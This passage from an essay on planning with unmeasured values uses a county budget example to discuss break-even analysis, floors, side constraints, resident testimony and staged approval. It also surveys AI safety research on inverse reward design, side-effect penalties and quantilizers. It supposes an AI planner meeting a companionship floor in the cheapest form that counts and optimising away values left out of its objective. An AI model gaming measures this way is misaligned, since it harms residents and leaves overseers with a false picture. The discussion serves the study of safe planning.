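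Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, suggests ways to make such judgements less arbitrary. He had often met the problem while running the White House office that reviews regulations. Agencies can sometimes set an upper or lower bound on the missing value, or compare it with something that already has an accepted value, like the day centre place. If they can do neither, they should say what information is missing and under what conditions the benefits would justify the costs.

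One of Sunstein's examples is a 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million and to bring $265 million to $396 million in benefits that it could price, but it went ahead anyway. The cameras would protect very young children, including some whose own parents would otherwise have run them over, and the usual figure of about $9 million for preventing a death didn't include the parents' lifelong anguish. The cameras would also make parking easier. Sunstein writes that, on most reasonable assumptions, the costs exceeded the priced benefits by at least $200 million, so anyone who supported the rule had to believe that the unpriced benefits were worth at least that much.

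The access rule for toilets shows how much can depend on officials' own judgement. The Department of Justice's *Additional benefits of water closet clearance standards* calculated two break-even figures by dividing the annual shortfall for each type of door by the number of visits. Officials thought the lower figure, 5 cents a visit, was far less than the privacy and safety were worth, and the higher one, $2.20, was roughly right and probably a little low. The decision at $2.20 was therefore fairly close, and they based it on experience rather than on asking wheelchair users for a figure. Their main calculation had priced better access using the value of people's time, which the Department acknowledged left out the value of taking part in public life without embarrassment.

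Some people object that no sum of money is equivalent to dignity. Sunstein agrees that human goods differ in kind, but argues that an agency can't avoid giving dignity some value when it decides how much to spend on protecting it. *Virtue Analysis*, a reply to his article, considers break-even analysis an important step towards bringing values such as dignity into administration without giving up rational methods. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) accepts that the final decision rests with the president and his appointees, and asks whether analysts can help them make it. A break-even figure doesn't make the decision, but it helps by showing officials what they would have to believe about the unmeasured benefits to justify the cost.

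An AI planner could make the method easier to use. The councillors can't tell how much closing the library contributes to a plan with thousands of linked changes, but they can ask for the best plan that keeps it open. If the original plan saves £3 million a year and the one that keeps the library open saves £2.94 million, keeping the library costs £60,000 a year, or £15 a visit. The councillors can make this comparison without understanding either plan, but they have to trust both forecasts and know that the library matters.

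The councillors also have to compare the combined losses with the total savings. Suppose the plan saves £3 million and causes 300 unmeasured losses. If the councillors ask whether the library alone is worth £3 million, they will say no, and they will say the same about the lunch club and every other item. Each answer would be sensible, but they could end up approving the plan even if the losses averaged more than £10,000 each and together outweighed the savings.

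### Rough numbers and floors

Reviewers can also set a floor, a minimum that the plan must leave in place. In the hundred-unit town, where an optimiser moved resources from companionship to wealth and health, true value started at 10.09 and could have reached 10.52. The table shows what the same optimiser would do with a floor.

| Floor for companionship | Wealth and health, each | True value |
|---:|---:|---:|
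| 5 | 47.5 | 9.33 |
| 20 | 40 | 10.37 |
| 30 | 35 | 10.51 |
| 50 | 25 | 10.35 |
| 80 | 10 | 8.99 |

Any floor between about 13 and 60 leaves the town at least as well off as at the start. Somebody who picked 20 because it was a round number would get most of the possible benefit.

This seems to contradict Yankelovich, who called it artificial and misleading to give an arbitrary number to something that is hard to measure. He was right that such a number can be mistaken for knowledge. A weight of 0.02 for companionship ruined the town while making the objective look complete. But leaving companionship out amounts to choosing zero, which does more damage than any floor in the table. A rough figure is useful if the result would be acceptable across most of the plausible range and people remember that they made the figure up.

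A sensible floor is usually easier to choose than a sensible weight, because people can start from what they have now. The original town began with 60 units of companionship, so a floor at half that level would be 30, which is almost ideal. But in a town that began with only 20 units of companionship and 40 each of wealth and health, a floor at half would be 10, and true value would fall from 10.37 to 9.92. A floor at today's level avoids that danger but can also prevent any improvement, as it would in the original town.

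If reviewers are unsure where to set the floor, they should probably set it too high rather than too low. In this example, setting it 20 units below the ideal level reduces true value by 0.39, while setting it 20 units above reduces it by 0.24.

The county's greater difficulty is that companionship has no unit of measurement. If the councillors require a minimum number of hours of contact, the planner will tend to provide exactly that many in the cheapest form that counts, perhaps as weekly calls from a chatbot. They might do better to require a warm room within walking distance, staffed by a person and open 20 hours a week. An inspector could check all of that without reading the plan. The room might still be empty if another part of the plan had moved the bus people took to get there.

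### Limits that protect each person

If a floor on companionship applies to a whole town, one lively street may meet it while some people elsewhere have none. A side constraint can protect each person separately. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the term in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) to argue that people's rights limit what anyone may do to them, even to prevent more rights violations elsewhere. Under such a constraint, the county couldn't justify humiliating one passenger on the grounds that it spared two others.

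Reviewers then have to recognise violations. An inspector could easily enforce a ban on cards that reveal a passenger's income. However, the planner, looking for the cheapest option still allowed, might give passengers who travel free a separate queue. A ban on humiliating anyone would cover both, but somebody would have to notice the queue among thousands of changes and understand how it would feel to stand in it. Broad rules like this are harder to get round than narrow ones, but they depend on judgement that reviewers of an unfamiliar plan may lack.

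Uncertainty causes another difficulty. Every bus timetable carries some risk that a driver will humiliate a passenger, so a rule against any such risk would forbid every timetable. If the councillors accept a risk of one in 10,000 instead, they have chosen a number, and they may then ask what it would cost to make it one in 20,000. Rights still have a use, because a county can absolutely forbid its staff to humiliate people on purpose, even if it can only reduce the risk that someone will do so by accident.

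Some rights don't depend on a reviewer spotting the violation, because the person affected can invoke them. A patient can refuse an operation without understanding the hospital's budget. Similarly, the county could let any resident opt out of the booking system and choose their own appointments, or appeal to an official who can overrule it. This would protect small choices that no councillor would have thought to list. It works less well if people who opt out have to wait three weeks longer, and it can't help when a library closes, since nobody can opt out of the closure.

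### Hearing from the people affected

Counts can mislead even when they are accurate, because the same change can mean different things in different places. Ben Connable, a RAND analyst and former Marine officer, studied how American forces judged progress in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *Embracing the Fog of War*, a review of his 2012 report, describes two hypothetical hamlets where the number of roadside bombs rises. In one, a defeated enemy is making a last effort, while in the other, insurgents are settling in. Adding the two increases together would hide this difference.

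Library visit counts can pose the same problem. If visits rise by a tenth in two villages, one library may have started a popular toddler group, while people may be going to the other to keep warm because they have stopped heating their homes. The librarians would know the reasons, but the county total wouldn't show them.

Connable recommended "contextual assessment", in which units at each level of command write narrative reports and those above them add their own analysis. A general can then trace a judgement back to what officers in a particular district thought was happening. Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012) notes that the Defense Department published new guidance on assessment after Connable finished his manuscript, and that the international force in Afghanistan revised its own process. Neither change shows that narrative reports lead to better decisions. Officers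 can exaggerate in words as easily as in numbers, and the Americans introduced the hamlet ratings in Vietnam because they wanted something better than local officials' opinions.

Thomas and Uminsky propose using several measures alongside qualitative accounts, without combining the measures into one score. They cite Clifford Chance, a law firm that used to base bonuses only on billable hours and replaced that measure with seven criteria, including mentoring, quality of work and integrity. Several measures are harder to manipulate than one, and they may also make surrogation less likely. But the firm still has to turn seven criteria into one bonus, and all seven can omit the same thing.

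Qualitative accounts can help reviewers find what the measures leave out. Thomas and Uminsky quote Chris Wiggins, the chief data scientist of The New York Times, who points out that nobody can predict everything users will experience, so nobody can know in advance what to measure. They also want the people most affected to help develop the measures, rather than comment on them afterwards. Their argument relies on cases in which a single measure went wrong, and they didn't test whether their own proposal would have done better.

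Testimony works well for plans that reviewers can't follow, because residents need to understand only what will happen to them. The county could send each household a one-page notice that its library will close, its bus will come at 3.40 and a driverless minibus will take people to the clinic. A volunteer driver could reply that the trips to the clinic are the best part of his week, without knowing anything about the several thousand other changes.

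The councillors couldn't read every reply, and a summary might reduce his answer to one more "concern about transport". They could instead read a random sample in full. If 5 per cent of residents are volunteer drivers and everyone replies, a sample of 50 letters has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one from a driver. By contrast, the drivers' loss would hardly show in the county's average well-being score. But if the plan harmed only one resident in 200, a sample of that size would have a 22 per cent chance of including a letter from someone harmed, so the councillors should also look for people with an unusual amount to lose.

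People who reply may still misjudge how a change will affect them, and some who depend most on a service may never write to a council. Reviewers also have to decide how much one moving letter should count against a forecast, because a well-written letter can get more weight than a larger loss to people who write badly.

### Planners that allow for omissions

Developers could reduce the burden on reviewers by building planners that don't treat an objective as complete. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a simulated robot treat its objective as evidence of what its designer wanted. The designer had chosen rewards for crossing grass, following paths and reaching a target, without thinking of lava. When lava appeared on a new map, a robot that took the objective literally would cross it if that was the shortest way. The robot that treated the objective as evidence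 generally went round, because its planning accounted for the possibility that the designer might have wanted to avoid lava but had no reason to mention it.

The hundred-unit town shows how uncertainty about what matters can help. Suppose the optimiser assigns equal chances to companionship mattering as much as wealth or health and to it not mattering at all. Companionship then has an average weight of one half, so the best division is 40 units each for wealth and health and 20 for companionship, the same as with a floor of 20. If the optimiser assigns only a 1 per cent chance to companionship mattering, it leaves about half a unit for companionship, and the town is far worse off than at the start.

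The robot could be careful about lava only because it could tell lava from grass. A county planner whose model leaves out who meets whom at the library can't be careful about those meetings. Uncertainty about the objective therefore helps reviewers only with goods that the model includes but somebody forgot to value.

Other researchers have tried penalising side effects. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) penalised a simulated agent for making previously reachable situations unreachable. In one small test world, the agent had to move a box out of its way without pushing it into a corner where it would be stuck permanently. Turner and colleagues (2020) instead penalised changes in an agent's ability to pursue other goals. They tested this in SafeLife, a set of computer puzzles in which careless moves destroy existing patterns, and found that agents did less damage even when the other goal was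 randomly generated.

That last result is encouraging because it suggests that a planner can protect some things without knowing which of them people value. But a box in a corner is much simpler than a friendship. Such a penalty would discourage the county from selling the library building, an obvious and lasting change, but it might not discourage a timetable that brings two friends to the village on different days. It would also discourage large changes that residents want, and somebody has to decide how heavy to make it.

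A planner could also choose at random from the better options in a trusted set, instead of taking the best option it can find anywhere. Thomas and Uminsky mention this method, called a quantilizer, which comes from the AI researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose the trusted set is every plan that the county's own officers might plausibly have written, and that one in 1,000 of those would badly damage residents' friendships. If the planner picks at random from the top-scoring tenth, its chance of picking a damaging plan is at most one in 100. A planner that always takes the highest-scoring plan might pick a damaging one every time.

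Taylor's case was mathematical. The protection usually means choosing a plan that scores lower than the best one, and it depends on the trusted set. County officers have written many library budgets but never a plan with thousands of linked changes, so nobody knows how safe a typical one would be.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) calls for giving planners a better account of what people value, through "thick models of value". These would separate the values people hold on reflection from passing preferences and take account of the relationships in which they choose. Such a model might record that a woman goes to the library to be of use to her friend, and not just that she goes twice a week. The proposal is mainly a research programme and doesn't show that a planner with such a model would protect her friendship.

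Some of the same researchers had already tested a way of collecting values. In a 2024 study, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman asked 500 Americans to discuss difficult questions, such as how an AI system should advise someone considering an abortion. Participants used a chatbot to help them put into words what they thought mattered, then judged which values were wiser in a given situation. About 89 per cent felt well represented by the process. That is a good sign for the interviews, but people can feel this way and still dislike the plan the process produces.

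### Approving a plan in stages

Reviewers who can't judge a plan in advance may still be able to judge its results if they approve it in small stages. Suppose the hundred-unit town lets the optimiser take ten units of companionship, then asks residents whether life is better before letting it take ten more. True value rises from 10.09 to 10.35, 10.49 and 10.51 over the first three stages, then falls to 10.37 in the fourth. If residents notice the drop, the town can return to 30 units of companionship, which is very close to the best possible result, without anyone measuring companionship or understanding the optimiser.

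Staging works only if the loss shows before the next stage begins. Residents would soon notice the loss of a bus service, but friendships can take years to fade after people stop meeting by chance. People's sense of autonomy may also change late, as it seemed to when ChatGPT users gave up AI. So the county might need to wait a year between stages, even if journey times settled within a month.

People can also get used to a gradual loss. If the councillors ask only whether this year is worse than last year, residents may accept ten small cuts that they would have refused as one large one. The councillors should ask for comparisons with life before the plan began, and could leave a few villages unchanged so that people don't have to rely on memory. They also need to keep each stage reversible, perhaps by renting out the library instead of selling it, and by letting the volunteers drive one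 day a week while the county tries out the minibus.

Some plans are hard to divide into stages. A new timetable may save money only after the clinics have moved, so the first stage could look like a failure even if the whole plan would succeed. Councillors who can't follow the plan will struggle to tell whether the planner is right to ask for patience. They can at least ask for the best plan that proceeds in reversible stages and compare the two forecasts. If the staged plan is forecast to save £2.8 million a year instead of £3 million, the county would give up £200,000 a year to keep the option of reversing course.
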